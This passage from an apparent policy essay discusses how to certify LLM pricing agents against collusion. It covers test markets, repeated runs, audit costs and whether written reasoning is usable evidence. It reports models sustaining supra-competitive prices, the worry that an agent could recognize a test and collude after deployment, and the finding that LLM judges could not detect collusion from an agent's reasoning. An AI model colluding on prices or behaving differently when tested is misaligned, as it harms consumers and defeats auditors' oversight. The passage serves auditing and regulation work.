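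- The tests stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers can't train agents to pass them.
- The tester measures actual prices and profits. The agent has to price sensibly near the competitive benchmark, and low profits alone are not enough.
- The agent faces a variety of opponents, including copies of itself and sellers known to collude or compete.
- The certificate covers one prompt template. Extra instructions, fine-tuning or changes to the model's activations make it void, much as altering a product can void its safety certificate.

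Regret would suit the second principle better than the profit index. In a test market, the auditor knows demand and costs, so can calculate regret exactly, without needing random prices or billions of periods. Regret also identifies agents whose prices are too high or too low to earn a good profit.

The strongest evidence for using a variety of tests is how much results change with the market. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's profit index fell from 0.98 with two sellers to 0.36 with three, and GPT-5's fell from 0.56 to 0.27. A certificate based on three-seller markets would therefore provide little evidence about a market with two. Riemer and colleagues distinguish a narrow certificate, for one product, prompt, price scale and region, from a broad one that covers a model in many uses. Their steering method carried over to other price scales and models, which they find encouraging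 for broad certificates, but the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 favor narrow ones.

Auditors also need to test the same agent in the same market many times, because outcomes vary between runs. Of GPT-5.2's eight markets in Tran and Yu's study, two had cartel-like prices, one had prices above the monopoly level, one had sellers charging different prices, two had low prices, and two had prices that were still falling after 100 periods. If an agent colludes in a quarter of its markets, five test runs will miss the collusion 24 percent of the time, while twenty will almost always detect it. Twenty runs of 300 periods for each combination of five opponents, three cost levels and three demand levels would require 270,000 pricing decisions.

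The computing for an audit is affordable. Tran and Yu spent about $245 on OpenAI's models for their whole study. Designing realistic private markets, replacing them regularly and repeating the tests after every model update would cost much more. A large developer could spread that expense over many customers, but a small shop that writes its own prompt could not.

Many agents would fail a strict requirement to price competitively. In two-seller markets, none of the nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive* had an average profit index within 0.18 of zero. Four were above zero and five below, some far below. The researchers ran every model with two prompts, one of which included a reminder that a lower price may increase sales. They did not train any of the models to price competitively, and trained versions might do better. But a strict requirement introduced today could amount to a ban on language-model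 pricing in many markets.

Riemer and colleagues consider the objection that certification would hold machines to a stricter standard than managers, who may legally watch their rivals and keep prices high. They reply that the law tolerates tacit collusion among people because it is difficult for them and hard to prove, not because it is harmless. If software makes it easy, the reason for tolerance disappears. This reply is persuasive for agents that reliably sustain high prices. It does not justify their recommendation to presume that every reasoning model colludes, since several models in these experiments undercut each other until prices fell below the competitive level.

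Hartline, Long and Zhang raise a more basic objection to test markets. A real agent can receive so many different inputs that a tester can try only a tiny share of them, and the market may present others. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. They also cite Volkswagen's diesel cars, which met emission limits in the laboratory and exceeded them on the road. Riemer and colleagues worry that an agent might likewise recognize a test, price competitively during it, and collude after deployment, with no sign of this in its written reasoning, though they did not observe this. Testers with access to the model's activations could look there for signs that it has recognized the test, but nobody has shown that this works for pricing agents.

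An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing the test results with the agent's behavior in the real market. The firm would log everything its agent reads and every price it sets. The auditor would then give some of the logged inputs to the certified agent and check whether its prices match the logged ones. Because answers vary between calls, the auditor would have to compare the distribution of many answers rather than single prices. A mismatch would suggest that the firm had changed the agent or the prompt. If the prices matched but regret was much higher in the real market than in the tests, the tests would have missed something, and the agency could withdraw the certificate.

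### Written reasoning as evidence

Reading an agent's reasoning may not be an adequate substitute for testing its behavior. Riemer and colleagues had seven language models judge the reasoning of their steered agents, whose behavior ranged from almost perfectly competitive to highly collusive. None of the judges could tell the competitive agents from the collusive ones. On average, the correlation between steering strength and the judges' estimated probability of collusion was 0.03. When the judges gave scores from 1 to 10 instead, the more collusive agents scored slightly lower, though this may be chance.

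Steering may make reasoning look less informative than it normally is, because it changes the agent's internal activations directly. When the researchers instead used the prompt to order agents to collude, the agents' reasoning changed noticeably. *Faithful yet Collusive* studied unsteered agents and found that the most collusive of its nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, openly stated its cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, so an auditor could have caught it by reading what it wrote. GPT-5 also priced above the competitive level, but its account of what influenced its prices was the most accurate of the nine. An auditor looking for agents that misreport their reasoning would therefore have ranked it the least suspicious.

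The text does have some influence on prices. When Fish and colleagues implanted sentences about avoiding price wars in GPT-4's plans, prices rose by about four cents. Such sentences are therefore relevant evidence, but the effect was small, and they don't show what the agent would do to a rival. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses and did retaliate, while open models mentioned them in up to 16 percent and did not retaliate. *Colosseum* (2026), which audits groups of language-model agents on cooperative tasks outside pricing, uses the term "collusion-on-paper" for cases where agents set out to collude but the results show almost no effect.

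Keppo and colleagues point out that authorities can't verify what human executives were thinking either, and that enforcement against tacit collusion targets conduct. An auditor can treat an agent's written reasoning as a lead to investigate. If an agent keeps writing that it must not provoke its rival, the auditor has a good reason to force a price cut in a test market and see what happens. The auditor should also run this test on agents that never mention their rivals.
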